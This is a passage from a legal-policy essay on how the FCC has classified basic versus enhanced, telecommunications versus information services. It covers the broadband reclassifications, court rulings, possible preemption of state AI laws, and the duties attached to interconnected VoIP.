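Mixed services raised the opposite worry, that a carrier could avoid common carrier duties by adding processing to an ordinary transmission service. In 1995 the FCC considered AT&T's frame relay service, which carried data between business sites and which a manufacturers' association wanted declared basic. The FCC held that frame relay was a basic service and that AT&T was also selling an enhanced service built on top of it. AT&T could not avoid those duties for the basic service by combining it with the enhanced one.

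Voicemail is hard to classify. A subscriber who phones in to hear messages is interacting with stored information, so voicemail is enhanced. Yet message-switching, which also stored a message and delivered it unaltered, counted as communications under Computer I. One commissioner thought the FCC had defined basic service too narrowly and could have included voice storage, which carriers had offered within the network for years. A home answering machine does much the same job as voicemail, but the FCC classified it as equipment.

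Functions that merely support a call, such as call forwarding, speed dialling and directory assistance, are the hardest to classify under the 1980 definitions. They all use stored information, so on a literal reading they are enhanced. Cannon explains that the FCC had always meant to separate computers that help run the network from computers that people interact with, but customers do interact with these functions. The FCC called them "adjunct to basic" and regulated them as basic because they help people use the telephone service without changing its fundamental character.

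This was sensible, but it brought back some of the judgment about purpose that Computer II was supposed to remove. People who call directory assistance and people who call for sports scores are both retrieving stored information. The only important difference is that the first group wants it in order to make another call. The FCC now had to make such judgments only for a small group of functions, rather than for every hybrid service as under Computer I.

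### Did the line help the internet grow?

Internet access was an enhanced service, so companies could offer it without common carrier regulation. In the FCC staff paper *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, Oxman (1999) argues that this policy helped the internet flourish, as did exempting enhanced service providers from the access charges that long-distance companies paid to local telephone companies. An internet provider could instead rent ordinary business lines at a flat monthly rate. By 1999 hundreds of providers were selling unlimited dial-up access for less than $20 a month.

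In *The Federal Computer Commission*, Werbach (2005) also thinks that the FCC's rules for computers, including those from the inquiries, mostly did good. The FCC was regulating how computers connected to the telephone network before the personal computer existed, so he rejects the idea that the industry thrived because the government stayed away.

Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, argues that the inquiries get too much credit. In the 1960s and 1970s, other FCC proceedings gave customers the right to attach their own devices to the network, connect private networks to it, and share or resell lines. Data services were growing before the FCC adopted the basic and enhanced categories in 1980, so Blevins considers Computer II more an effect of that growth than a cause. He does think the inquiries helped in a less obvious way, through comments that documented how badly the telephone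 network served computer users. In an example from Oxman that supports this, AT&T cut its minimum charge from three minutes to one in early 1970 after the computer industry asked for shorter periods, before the FCC had decided anything in Computer I.

Blevins's timing argument is convincing for the early data networks but weaker for dial-up internet access, which became popular in the 1990s, when the 1980 categories and the exemption from access charges were both in force. The categories probably helped then, because a new provider could be confident that it was not a common carrier. But its customers could reach it only because the telephone companies were still regulated. Blevins points out that people who cite the inquiries as a success for deregulation often omit this.

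The line also caused problems. Samet warned in 1978 that separating computing from communications would produce artificial distinctions that could hold back efficiency and technical progress. Protocol conversion is a fair example, since it was useful but the FCC discouraged carriers from doing it in the most convenient place. The exemption from access charges also gave companies a reason to dispute how services were classified. Northwestern Bell, a local telephone company, asked the FCC to make another company pay the charges for a service called Talking Yellow Pages. According to Northwestern Bell, FCC staff had said that the service was enhanced and therefore exempt.

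Still, much of the expense came from keeping telephone monopolies from abusing their position, which would have been difficult under any definition. Computer II took five years and thousands of pages of comments, but it ended the need for rulings like the one on the Dataspeed. Although the line was somewhat arbitrary in borderline cases, it was on balance worth having, at least while the companies that owned the telephone lines faced little competition.

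### From agency rule to statute

Congress wrote a version of the distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. "Telecommunications" means transmitting information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a telecommunications service, whatever facilities it uses, and is a common carrier for that service. An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available ...".

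The FCC read these terms as largely matching basic and enhanced service. The Act's definition of an information service also excludes supporting functions, meaning the use of information-processing capabilities to manage, control or operate a telecommunications system or to manage a telecommunications service.

An office agent sold over the internet would probably be an information service under the 1996 definitions, since it stores, retrieves and processes information. It would fall into that category whether it was buying printer paper or ranking 200 job applicants, because the definitions separate transmission from nearly everything else that people do with information. The category can therefore cover AI agents, but it fits them poorly because it doesn't reflect the important differences between their tasks.

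The 1996 Act also made the line harder to move. In 1980 the FCC had replaced the Computer I categories with a new pair without asking Congress. After 1996 it could still decide which category a service belonged to, but it could not rewrite the categories or add a third between them. The Act did give the FCC more control over the consequences of a category through forbearance, the statutory power to lift duties that the category would otherwise impose. Tamm had approved only a limited version of this power in 1982.

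The definitions suited the internet of 1996 quite well. Most home users went online by dialling an internet provider over a telephone line, so they usually bought a telecommunications service from one company and an information service from another. With broadband, a single company often sold the line and the internet access together, and the FCC has changed its position several times on which category the combined service belongs in.

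## Broadband as a telecommunications service or an information service

Between 2002 and 2024 the FCC reclassified broadband three times, while the definitions in the 1996 Act stayed the same. The classification mattered because only the provider of a telecommunications service is a common carrier. A common carrier must offer its customers fair terms, let other carriers connect to its network, and pay into the federal fund that subsidises phone and internet service.

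From the late 2000s, most of the argument was about net neutrality rules, which stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC first tried to impose such rules without treating broadband as common carriage. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency decisions, rejected this approach in 2010 and 2014. After that, the FCC could impose net neutrality only by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service.

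### From dial-up to cable

Judge Griffin sets out most of the history in *In re MCP No. 185* (also known as *Ohio Telecom v. FCC*), the 2025 Sixth Circuit case that ended the FCC's reversals.

| Year | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FCC's Stevens Report on internet access | Information service |
| 1998 | FCC ruling on DSL transmission | Telecommunications service |
| 2002 | FCC ruling on cable internet | Information service |
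| 2005 | Supreme Court, *Brand X* | Upheld the 2002 ruling |
| 2015 | FCC order under President Obama | Telecommunications service |
| 2018 | FCC order under President Trump | Information service |
| 2024 | FCC order under President Biden | Telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit, *Ohio Telecom* | Information service |

The two rulings of 1998 concerned different things, though they look contradictory. The Stevens Report, which the FCC wrote for Congress, was about companies that connected people to the internet, usually by dial-up. These companies typically owned no telephone lines. The FCC reasoned that their subscribers could fetch and read web pages because the companies offered a capability for retrieving information.

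DSL was a faster way of sending data over an ordinary phone line. The phone company put one modem in the customer's home and another in its own office, then carried the traffic to wherever the customer chose, such as an internet provider. The phone company did not alter the data or provide internet access itself, so the FCC classified DSL as a telecommunications service, and no commenter disagreed.

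Cable companies sold the line and the internet access together. In 2002 the FCC decided that this was one integrated product and classified all of it as an information service. Between 2005 and 2007 it classified broadband over phone lines, power lines and wireless networks the same way.

### Cars, pizza and the word "offering"

The Supreme Court heard the challenge to the cable ruling in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Nobody disputed that internet access, apart from the line, was an information service. The Court had to decide whether a cable company also offered its customers a telecommunications service because its cable ran to their homes.

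The answer depended on the word "offering" in the definition of a telecommunications service. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, thought it natural to say that a company offers the finished product its customers see. A car dealer, for example, offers cars and would not normally claim to offer engines and chassis as well. On this view, transmission is a component of cable internet, and the company offers only the finished service.

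Justice Scalia dissented, comparing the cable company to a pizzeria. A pizzeria that bakes pizzas and brings them to customers' homes offers delivery, and a caller would be baffled to be told otherwise. Scalia thought a cable company likewise offered both the computing and the connection that carried it. His reading would have made the company a common carrier for the connection.

Both comparisons fairly describe how people use the word "offer". The majority held that the word was ambiguous and that the FCC had chosen a permissible meaning, so the ruling upheld the FCC's 2002 choice without requiring the FCC to keep it.

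### How opposite answers both survived

The Court's approach came from *Chevron*, a 1984 case. Under *Chevron*, a court first asked whether the statute clearly answered the question. If it did not, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen a different one. *Brand X* extended this to questions that courts had already answered. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2000 that cable internet included a telecommunications service, but the FCC could decide otherwise because the Ninth Circuit had not found the statute unambiguous.

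Because it gave the FCC this much deference, the D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 order, which classified broadband as a telecommunications service, and the 2018 order, which reversed that classification. In each case the court asked whether the FCC's reading was permissible, and an ambiguous word can have two permissible readings.

The power to revise its reading helps an agency when technology changes, but the FCC revised its reading between these orders even though broadband had changed little. The FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) said that the basic nature of the service was the same as when the Supreme Court decided *Brand X*. The administration had changed, and with it the membership of the FCC.

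The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, about a month after the government published the latest FCC order. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, though they can still learn from an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and held it consistently.

After *Loper Bright*, a court's earlier holding under *Chevron* that a specific agency action was lawful remained a precedent. The broadband companies argued that *Brand X* therefore decided the case in their favour. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because *Brand X* had upheld the 2002 cable ruling and the 2024 order was a different action. The companies had to win on the text of the statute, and the court ruled for them on that ground on January 2, 2025.

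Griffin wrote that applying *Loper Bright* could "end the FCC's vacillations". Another appeals court could disagree with the Sixth Circuit, but only if a future FCC first adopted a new order. On the four tests, the classification became more stable and much harder to update. If broadband changes and the present category no longer fits, the FCC can't simply change its reading as it did before, and Congress will probably have to act.

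### Two readings of the same definitions

In 2024 the FCC and the broadband companies agreed on most of the facts. They disagreed about what a broadband company has to do itself before it counts as offering an information service. The FCC's argument went roughly as follows:

1. Telecommunications means carrying the user's information unchanged.
2. Customers mainly see broadband as a way to send data to other companies' services and receive data from them.
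3. Companies such as Netflix and Google do the storing and processing, so they are the ones offering information services.
4. A broadband company carries the data to the public for a fee, so it offers a telecommunications service.

The court accepted the third step as far as Netflix and Google were concerned, but not the conclusion about the broadband company. Its own argument relied on a phrase that it thought the FCC had ignored, the "offering of a capability":

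1. A company offers an information service if it offers a capability for retrieving, storing or processing information via telecommunications. It does not have to do the retrieving, storing or processing itself.
2. Dictionaries from the 1990s define "capability" as a power or ability.
3. Broadband gives customers the ability to retrieve films from Netflix's servers and search results from Google's.
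4. Every information service needs transmission, since the definition includes the words "via telecommunications". The presence of transmission therefore does not create a second, separate service.
5. Broadband is an information service only, and its provider is not a common carrier.

Griffin found support in another section of the 1996 Act, which declares a policy of keeping the internet free from federal and state regulation and defines "interactive computer service" in a way that implies an information service can provide internet access. He also relied on the FCC's 1980 definition of enhanced service, which included interaction with stored information, and on the FCC's description of internet access as an information service two years after Congress adopted its version of that definition.

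The historical argument is strong for internet access as people bought it in 1998, but weaker for the line that carried it. DSL customers could also reach stored information through an internet provider, yet the FCC classified DSL as telecommunications that same year. The court answered that a DSL company sold only transport as far as the internet provider. This is true, but it means that something other than reaching stored information has to distinguish internet access from transport, and the court said little about what that is.

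### Is a telephone call an information service?

The FCC objected that the court's reading would turn even telephone service, the most familiar telecommunications service, into an information service, because a telephone company gives callers the ability to retrieve information, such as a recipe from a friend. Almost nothing would then be left to regulate as common carriage under the statute.

The Sixth Circuit replied that "information" has a narrower meaning in the statute. A thought becomes information in this sense only when someone puts it into a form such as sound or text. During a call, the speaker creates the sound and the telephone company transmits it. Retrieving information means interacting with data stored on a computer, which a conversation does not involve.

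The FCC then pointed out that people also use telephones to reach stored data, such as voicemail and call menus. The court answered that these may themselves be information services, but they are secondary to the telephone company's main product, transparent transmission.

This works for a voicemail service that the telephone company runs. It works less well for AT&T's Dial It service from the 1980 proceedings, or for any other recorded line. When someone else runs the recording, the telephone company gives its customer the ability to retrieve stored information from a third party, which is what the court said broadband does. To distinguish telephone service from broadband, the court has to say that telephones are mainly for conversation and broadband is mainly for retrieval. That may well be right, although people also hold conversations over broadband. But it is a judgment about a service's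 main purpose, like the ones that made the hybrid rules of Computer I hard to apply, and it does not follow from the word "capability".

### Address lookup, caching and the management exception

Another argument for the same result relied on processing that broadband companies do themselves, rather than on Netflix or Google. This processing includes the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use, and caching, which stores copies of popular material closer to customers so that it loads faster.

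In 2018 the FCC treated domain name lookup (DNS) and caching as information processing that was part of the broadband service itself. It said broadband would qualify as an information service even if "capability" required the provider to do more of the processing, because these functions were "functionally integrated" with transmission and customers could not buy one without the other.

The opposing argument relies on an exception in the definition of an information service, which excludes uses for the "management, control, or operation of a telecommunications system". Scalia had already argued in *Brand X* that DNS was little more than routing. On this view, DNS resembles directory assistance, which the FCC had regulated as basic service.

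The main question is whether a function that helps the customer can also count as managing the network. The FCC in 2018 wanted to limit the network management exception to functions that mainly help the company run its system. Its opponents thought that looking up an address through DNS helped both the customer and the company. They could also point out that customers can use another company's DNS, and that a broadband company generally cannot cache encrypted pages.

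In 2019 the D.C. Circuit applied *Chevron* and held only that the FCC's position on DNS and caching was reasonable. The Sixth Circuit did not reach the question, because it thought access to other companies' information was enough to make broadband an information service. Neither court settled the best reading of the exception, which courts now have to find. The comparison with directory assistance seems persuasive for DNS, since people rarely look up an address except to connect to it. Caching is harder to fit into the exception, because it involves storing the content that customers want.

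### Internet addresses in a telephone definition

Mobile broadband raised a separate problem about updating legal categories. A 1993 amendment treats a mobile service as common carriage if, among other things, it connects with "the public switched network". Congress told the FCC to define that term by regulation, which seems to allow the agency to keep the definition current.

In 2015 the FCC expanded its definition of "public switched network" to include networks that use public internet addresses as well as those that use ordinary telephone numbers. It repeated the expansion in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit rejected it. The court reasoned that the phrase meant the telephone network when Congress enacted it in 1993, and that the word "the" before it suggested a single network. It concluded that the FCC's power to define the term did not include the power to change its original meaning.

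A legislature that wants an agency to keep a category up to date may therefore have to say so more explicitly. A clause that lets the agency "define" a term might allow only small adjustments, so it would be safer to let the agency add new technologies to a list under stated criteria. Courts that disliked the result could still read such a clause narrowly, but they would have less room to do so.

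### Forbearance as a way to soften the choice

Common carriage came with many duties that the FCC did not want to apply to broadband, such as filing price lists with the government. The 1996 Act let the agency lift them through forbearance. The FCC must first find that a duty is not needed to keep rates and practices just and reasonable or to protect consumers, and that forbearance is in the public interest.

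The FCC relied heavily on this power in 2015, when it classified broadband as a telecommunications service but declined to apply more than 700 of its existing rules, including those on setting rates. It kept the general bans on unreasonable and discriminatory practices, which supported the net neutrality rules. The 2024 order followed the same pattern. According to the Sixth Circuit, the government said that the FCC had declined to apply "the bulk" of the common carrier requirements, including rate regulation and some reporting.

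Forbearance gave the FCC something close to the middle category that Congress had not written. It made the duties fit broadband much better and addressed the common complaint that broadband companies would face rules meant for a telephone monopoly. Opponents could reply that a later FCC might reimpose the duties, so companies investing over decades could not rely on the lighter rules.

The FCC can also use forbearance only to remove duties from a telecommunications service, not to add them to an information service. An agency that wanted five rules for broadband therefore had to claim authority for hundreds and then give most of them up, which made a modest policy look very large. When a Sixth Circuit panel suspended the 2024 order that August, it said that the classification of broadband was probably a "major question", which an agency may decide only with clear permission from Congress.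 The court did not need to rely on that point in its final opinion, and it mentioned forbearance only in a footnote.

### What the reversals cost

Moving broadband out of common carriage affected programmes that had little to do with net neutrality. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2018 order in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), it told the FCC to reconsider the order's effect on three of them.

One of the court's three concerns was Lifeline, which helps poor households pay for phone and internet service. The statute reserves Lifeline subsidies for telecommunications carriers, so it was unclear how the FCC could support a company that sold only broadband. Such a company also risked losing a federal right to attach its wires to utility poles, because that right belongs to telecommunications carriers and cable systems. The third concern was public safety, since emergency services depend on broadband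 and the FCC had not properly considered how its decision would affect them. In 2020 the FCC reviewed all three concerns and kept broadband classified as an information service.

The evidence on investment is less clear. The 2018 FCC said that removing broadband from common carriage would encourage companies to build networks by removing uncertainty and lowering compliance costs. *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment* (2017), by the economist George Ford, supports this claim. Ford compared American telecommunications investment with investment in other industries that had followed a similar path before 2010, when the FCC's chairman first proposed reclassification. He estimated that telecommunications investment between 2011 and 2015 was 20 to 30 percent lower than the comparison predicted, or about $30 billion to $40 billion a year.

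Christopher Hooton reached the opposite conclusion in *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2019). He found that neither the 2010 nor the 2015 net neutrality rules had an effect on American telecommunications investment.

The studies measure slightly different things. Ford tried to measure the effect of the threat of reclassification, since most of the period he studied came before the FCC reclassified broadband. Hooton tested the effect of changes in the net neutrality rules. Unlike the 2010 rules, the 2015 rules came with reclassification, so his 2015 result combines the effects of the rules and reclassification. Ford's estimate is very large for a threat that had not yet been carried out, and it depends on whether the other industries show how much telecommunications companies would have invested without the threat. Together, the studies don't establish that classification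 reduced investment, although they cannot rule out a smaller effect.

Litigation over the same few definitions occupied companies, agencies and courts for more than twenty years. For much of that time, a broadband company could not be sure which duties it would have after the next election.

### AI as an information service

Most AI services sold over the internet easily fit the definition of an information service, and both sides of the broadband dispute assumed that they do. The FCC listed "machine learning capabilities" among its examples of processing information both in 2018, when it wanted to deregulate broadband, and in 2024, when it wanted to regulate broadband.

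This classification makes it hard for the FCC to override state AI laws. An agency can displace state law only where it has authority of its own, and the FCC has very little authority over information services. When the FCC gave up most of its power over broadband, it also tried to stop states from passing their own net neutrality laws. The D.C. Circuit held in *Mozilla* that it could not.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked the FCC to consider whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work. On September 30, the FCC voted unanimously to ask for public comment in two proceedings, one on wireless networks and one on wireline networks, according to Bonner and Tate (2025) in *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*. Regulatory Oversight reports that the wireline notice contained a single sentence on AI, in which the FCC asked whether state limits on the use of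 AI might effectively prohibit telecommunications service.

That wording comes from section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local laws that prohibit anyone from providing a "telecommunications service". FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the section covers laws that block modern infrastructure. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* objects that the section does not mention infrastructure, and that AI is not a telecommunications service even if it counts as infrastructure.

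Arizona, California, 20 other states and the District of Columbia made a similar argument in December 2025. In their *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), they call AI "a classic information service" and cite the Sixth Circuit's remark that everyone agrees companies like Netflix and Google provide information services. They add that section 253 applies only if a state law actually or effectively prohibits telecommunications service, and that the possibility of prohibition is not enough. State laws on deepfakes or on the use of AI to set rents do not come close to prohibiting telecommunications service.

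The industry's better argument concerns AI inside the telephone network. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, urged the FCC to use its power under section 253. According to the states' filing, INCOMPAS's examples of relevant AI included call routing and fraud detection. A state law that prevented a carrier from routing calls by software might prohibit telecommunications service. But this could justify overriding only that law, and perhaps only as it applied to carriers. This argument would not justify overriding a state rule about how the office agent ranks 200 job applicants, because a carrier can provide phone service without ranking job applicants.

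Public Knowledge goes further and suggests that AI may not be an information service. An information service operates "via telecommunications", and an AI product delivered over broadband may not meet that condition if broadband is itself an information service. This argument seems to confuse telecommunications, meaning plain transmission, with a telecommunications service. The Sixth Circuit held that broadband companies do not offer the public a telecommunications service, but it accepted that they use telecommunications to deliver what they sell. An AI product can therefore still reach its users via telecommunications. If Public Knowledge were right, the FCC's position would be even weaker, because AI would fall outside both categories.

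The FCC can still regulate the office agent when it phones a supplier in a synthetic voice, because the robocall law applies to the call whether or not the software making it is an information service.

### Where the FCC's attempts stand

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FCC chairman, Carr, to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Carr said the next day that the FCC would do so (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). But an executive order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (Route Fifty, 2025) cites an earlier Congressional Research Service report, according to which the FCC can override state law only if it has jurisdiction over the service in question.

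The order also gave the FCC 90 days to begin, counted from the day the Commerce Department published a list of burdensome state AI laws. Commerce was supposed to publish the list by March 11, 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the department had not publicly announced it.

In the wireline proceeding, the rules that the FCC (2026) proposed on June 25 mainly concern permits and fees for laying cable. They include a presumption against local governments that take more than 120 days to decide on an application. The agency's summary of the proposals does not include state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) gives November 5 as the deadline for replies.

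Even these narrower rules may exceed the FCC's power. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, supported asking for comment but pointed out that section 253 requires the FCC to override a particular law after finding that it violates the statute. She doubted that a court applying *Loper Bright* would let the agency override whole categories of local rules in advance. The same objection would apply more strongly to a general ruling against state AI laws.

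By late November 2026, the main federal attempts to displace those laws were the executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these is a statute. The leading House bill would bar states from imposing certain new obligations on AI developers, and one of its two sponsors wants to rewrite it to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

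## Internet telephony: attaching duties one function at a time

Internet telephony, or VoIP (voice over internet protocol), turns speech into packets of data and sends them over a broadband connection. The FCC has repeatedly changed the legal category of broadband itself, but for more than twenty years it has left open whether VoIP services that connect to the telephone network are telecommunications services or information services. Meanwhile, it has imposed duties on them one at a time.

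The European Union faced the same problem. It first used a single test, found that the test classified similar services differently, and then created a new category.

### Two rulings in 2004

Free World Dialup was a free service run by the company pulver.com. Members brought their own broadband connection and received a five- or six-digit number that worked only within the service. When one member called another, pulver.com's server reported whether the other person was online and at what internet address. The members' own devices then set up the call.

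In February 2004, the FCC ruled in *Petition for Declaratory Ruling that pulver.com's Free World Dialup is Neither Telecommunications* that Free World Dialup was an information service because it stored and supplied information about who was available. The FCC reasoned that pulver.com could not be offering telecommunications for a fee, since it transmitted nothing for its members and charged them nothing. The FCC limited the ruling to the service as it then stood and excluded any call that began or ended on the ordinary telephone network.

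Commissioner Copps thought even this went too far. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps, Dissenting*, he wrote that "we leap before we look" and objected that the FCC had chosen a label without working out what it meant for law enforcement, universal service or public safety.

Vonage was a harder case because it sold something much closer to a telephone line. Its customers had ordinary telephone numbers and could call anyone with a phone. In September 2003 Minnesota's regulator ordered Vonage to follow the state's rules for telephone companies, which meant getting permission to operate, filing price lists, and providing and funding 911 emergency service. The regulator relied on the state's own definition of telephone service and did not decide how federal law classified Vonage.

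In *Vonage Holdings Corporation Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2004), the FCC overrode Minnesota's order, and it did not classify Vonage either. Federal law gives the FCC authority over calls between states and leaves calls within a state to that state. Vonage had more than 275,000 subscribers, who could use the service wherever they had broadband, and the company said it did not know where they were. The FCC therefore concluded that Minnesota could not apply its telephone rules to calls within the state without also affecting other calls. It expressed no opinion on the state's general laws about fraud, tax and business practices.

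The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this ruling in 2007. According to WilmerHale's *Eighth Circuit Upholds FCC Order Preempting State Regulation of VoIP*, the court thought it was too early to decide about fixed VoIP, which customers use at a single address. The question came up again a decade later.

Pulver.com therefore had a label and almost no duties. Vonage had no label, and it could not tell which federal duties might follow.

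### Emergency calls and a new definition

Many VoIP companies, including Vonage, offered 911 only as an option. Urgent Communications' *Public safety gets its wish* explains that their customers' emergency calls went to administrative lines instead of to trained call takers, and arrived without the caller's location. When the FCC met in May 2005 to consider the problem, a woman from Florida described trying to reach 911 through Vonage after her three-month-old daughter stopped breathing. The call did not connect. She ran to a neighbour's house to phone, but the child died, as Converge Digest's *FCC Issues VoIP E911 Order* (2005) reported. The commissioners voted four to nothing to require emergency calling.

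They had to say which companies the rule covered, and so *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) introduced the term "interconnected VoIP service". A service fell within it if it met four conditions:

- it enabled two-way voice conversations in real time
- it required a broadband connection from the user's location
- it required equipment that worked with internet protocol
- it generally let users both receive calls from the telephone network and make calls to it

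The FCC based the last condition on what customers expect. People whose VoIP phone does nearly everything an ordinary phone does will reasonably assume that 911 works too. Vonage met all four conditions, while Free World Dialup failed the last.

Landlines have fixed locations, but a portable VoIP service often has no reliable way to locate its customers, so the 911 duty had to be different. The FCC told providers to collect a "Registered Location" from each customer and send it with every 911 call, along with a callback number. Providers had 120 days to comply. An ambulance could still go to the wrong place if a customer moved and forgot to update the address, and the FCC said it intended to require automatic location later.

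### Ancillary jurisdiction

Without a classification, the FCC could not use its powers over common carriers. It relied mainly on ancillary jurisdiction, which lets it regulate something the statute does not specifically put under its control if that helps it carry out a responsibility the statute does give it. This authority comes from a clause allowing the agency to make such rules "as may be necessary in the execution of its functions".

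The Supreme Court accepted this use of the clause in *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968). Cable companies were bringing Los Angeles stations into San Diego, and the FCC feared that local stations would lose their audience. The statute did not mention cable television, but it did make the FCC responsible for broadcasting, and the Court allowed restrictions that were reasonably ancillary to that responsibility. The Court limited this authority in 1979, when it struck down rules that made cable systems open channels to the public. Those rules treated cable companies much like common carriers, and the Act forbade treating broadcasters that way.

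The 2005 emergency rule had to fall within the FCC's general authority under the Act and serve one of the agency's responsibilities. It easily met the first condition because VoIP is communication by wire or radio. For the second, the FCC cited its duty to promote "safety of life and property". The agency also relied separately on its control over American telephone numbers, since Congress had told it to make 911 the universal emergency number and VoIP companies used ordinary numbers.

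The separate basis turned out to be prudent. In *Comcast Corp. v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit (2010) reviewed an FCC order against Comcast for interfering with customers' file sharing. The FCC had relied mainly on Congress's statements of internet policy. The court held that such statements do not by themselves create "statutorily mandated responsibilities", so the FCC could not base ancillary jurisdiction on them alone. The FCC has to connect each rule to a power that Congress gave it.

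### One duty at a time

After 2005 the FCC reused its definition for other duties and looked for a legal basis for each.

| Year | Duty on interconnected VoIP | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Connect emergency calls | Ancillary jurisdiction; control of telephone numbers |
| 2005 | Make lawful interception possible | A clause in the interception statute |
| 2006 | Pay into the universal-service fund | Section 254(d) of the Communications Act; ancillary jurisdiction |
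| 2007 | Protect records of customers' calls | Ancillary jurisdiction |
| 2007 | Let customers keep their numbers when they switch | Control of telephone numbers; ancillary jurisdiction |

The interception duty came from a different law, a 1994 statute that requires telecommunications carriers to build their networks so that the police can carry out authorised wiretaps. The statute has its own definition of a carrier, which can include a service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service. The FCC applied this clause in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), which made Vonage a telecommunications carrier for the purposes of the wiretap law while its status under the Communications Act remained undecided.

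Other duties followed, including providing access for disabled people and, in 2009, giving notice before shutting down a service. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2026) points out that the FCC by then considered interconnected VoIP "functionally indistinguishable from traditional telephone service". Congress also put the emergency duty into statute in a 2008 Act, which gave VoIP providers a right to connect to the emergency system. Later Acts dealt with accessibility and with calls that failed to reach rural areas.

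In 2010 Congress adopted the definition of interconnected VoIP that the FCC had written in its rules, including any later amendments. This gives the FCC clearer permission to update the category than it had with "the public switched network" in the mobile broadband dispute.

### Paying into the fund

The most revealing court case concerned payments to the universal-service fund, which subsidises service in rural areas and for schools, libraries and poor households. Section 254(d) requires carriers that offer interstate telecommunications services to contribute, and allows the FCC to require contributions from "any other provider of interstate telecommunications".

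A computer industry association argued that VoIP was an information service and that the FCC could not make information services pay. Judge Tatel rejected this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Vonage Holdings Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007). Information services reach users "via telecommunications", so a company selling one can still provide telecommunications as a component.

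*Brand X* posed an obvious difficulty because the Supreme Court had accepted that a car dealer offers cars but does not offer engines. Tatel answered that the fund provision uses the word "provide" rather than "offer", and he saw nothing strange in saying that a dealership provides both cars and engines. On the FCC's reading, he added, McDonald's provides beef as well as hamburgers. The payment duty could therefore apply to the part of the service that reached the telephone network, however the whole service was classified.

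Tatel was applying *Chevron*. After *Loper Bright*, a court considering a new duty based on the word "provide" might read it differently.

The FCC also had to decide how much VoIP companies owed. The fund takes a share of revenue from interstate and international calls, but Vonage did not know where its callers were. The FCC let companies assume that 64.9 percent of their revenue came from such calls, which was the figure for landline long distance. The figure for mobile phones was 37.1 percent. A VoIP company with $10 million in revenue would therefore owe contributions on $6.49 million of it, instead of $3.71 million under the mobile figure, unless it could show that its true share was lower.

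The court upheld the higher figure because two industry reports put the real share at 66.2 and 83.8 percent. But it struck down a rule that required VoIP companies, but not mobile companies, to get approval before relying on their own traffic studies. It also struck down a temporary suspension of the rule against charging for the same service at both wholesale and retail. An agency that borrows duties from older technologies has to explain each way it treats the new one differently.

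### When a court classifies instead

When one authority leaves a question open, another can still try to answer it. Charter Communications, which sold phone service over its cable network, moved its VoIP accounts from one affiliate, Charter Fiberlink, to a new one, Charter Advanced, to separate them from its regulated wholesale business. According to the Eighth Circuit's *Charter Advanced Servs. (MN), LLC v. Lange* (2018), this led Minnesota's commerce department to complain to the state regulator, which then tried to regulate Charter Advanced.

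The majority held that Charter's VoIP was an information service and that federal law displaced the state's rules. It relied on net protocol conversion, which happens when a call leaves the network in a different format than it entered in. When a Charter customer called someone on an older telephone line, Charter's equipment converted the internet packets into the older format. In the majority's view, this gave the customer a capability to transform information.

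The opposing argument, which the blog Telefrieden quotes, is that the same device cannot both leave information unchanged, as telecommunications requires, and transform it. The caller's words do arrive as spoken. The majority's view has some precedent, because the FCC had treated protocol processing as enhanced since 1980, but it makes the classification depend on the equipment at the other end. If the same Charter customer calls another internet phone, there may be nothing to convert.

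For that reason, the decision may not hold up over time. NTCA (2026), a trade association for rural carriers, argues that calls undergo no net conversion once every network uses internet protocol, and that VoIP is therefore a telecommunications service.

The decision also covers only the states in the Eighth Circuit. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, doubted that a federal policy of leaving a service unregulated could override state law at all. California's regulator later set up its own framework for interconnected VoIP, and two industry groups asked the FCC in January 2025 to rule on the framework.

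### Calls in one direction

The definition of interconnected VoIP covered only services that could both make and receive calls, so a company could avoid it by selling a service that did only one. Skype, for example, sold outgoing calls to ordinary numbers as SkypeOut and incoming calls as a separate product. Calling an ambulance requires only an outgoing call, but the 2005 rule did not cover SkypeOut on its own.

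In 2005 the FCC said it would expand the rules if necessary. In 2019 it extended the emergency-calling duty to services that only make calls, but changed its definition for that purpose alone. The same year, Congress passed a law against illegal robocalls, which includes a duty to authenticate caller ID that covers VoIP "whether or not the service is one-way or two-way". An earlier accessibility law already covered VoIP services outside the FCC's definition.

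These changes took fourteen years, a long time to leave a gap in emergency calling. But the result does follow the purpose of each duty, since a line that can only receive calls does not need 911, while one that can only make calls can still be used for robocalls.

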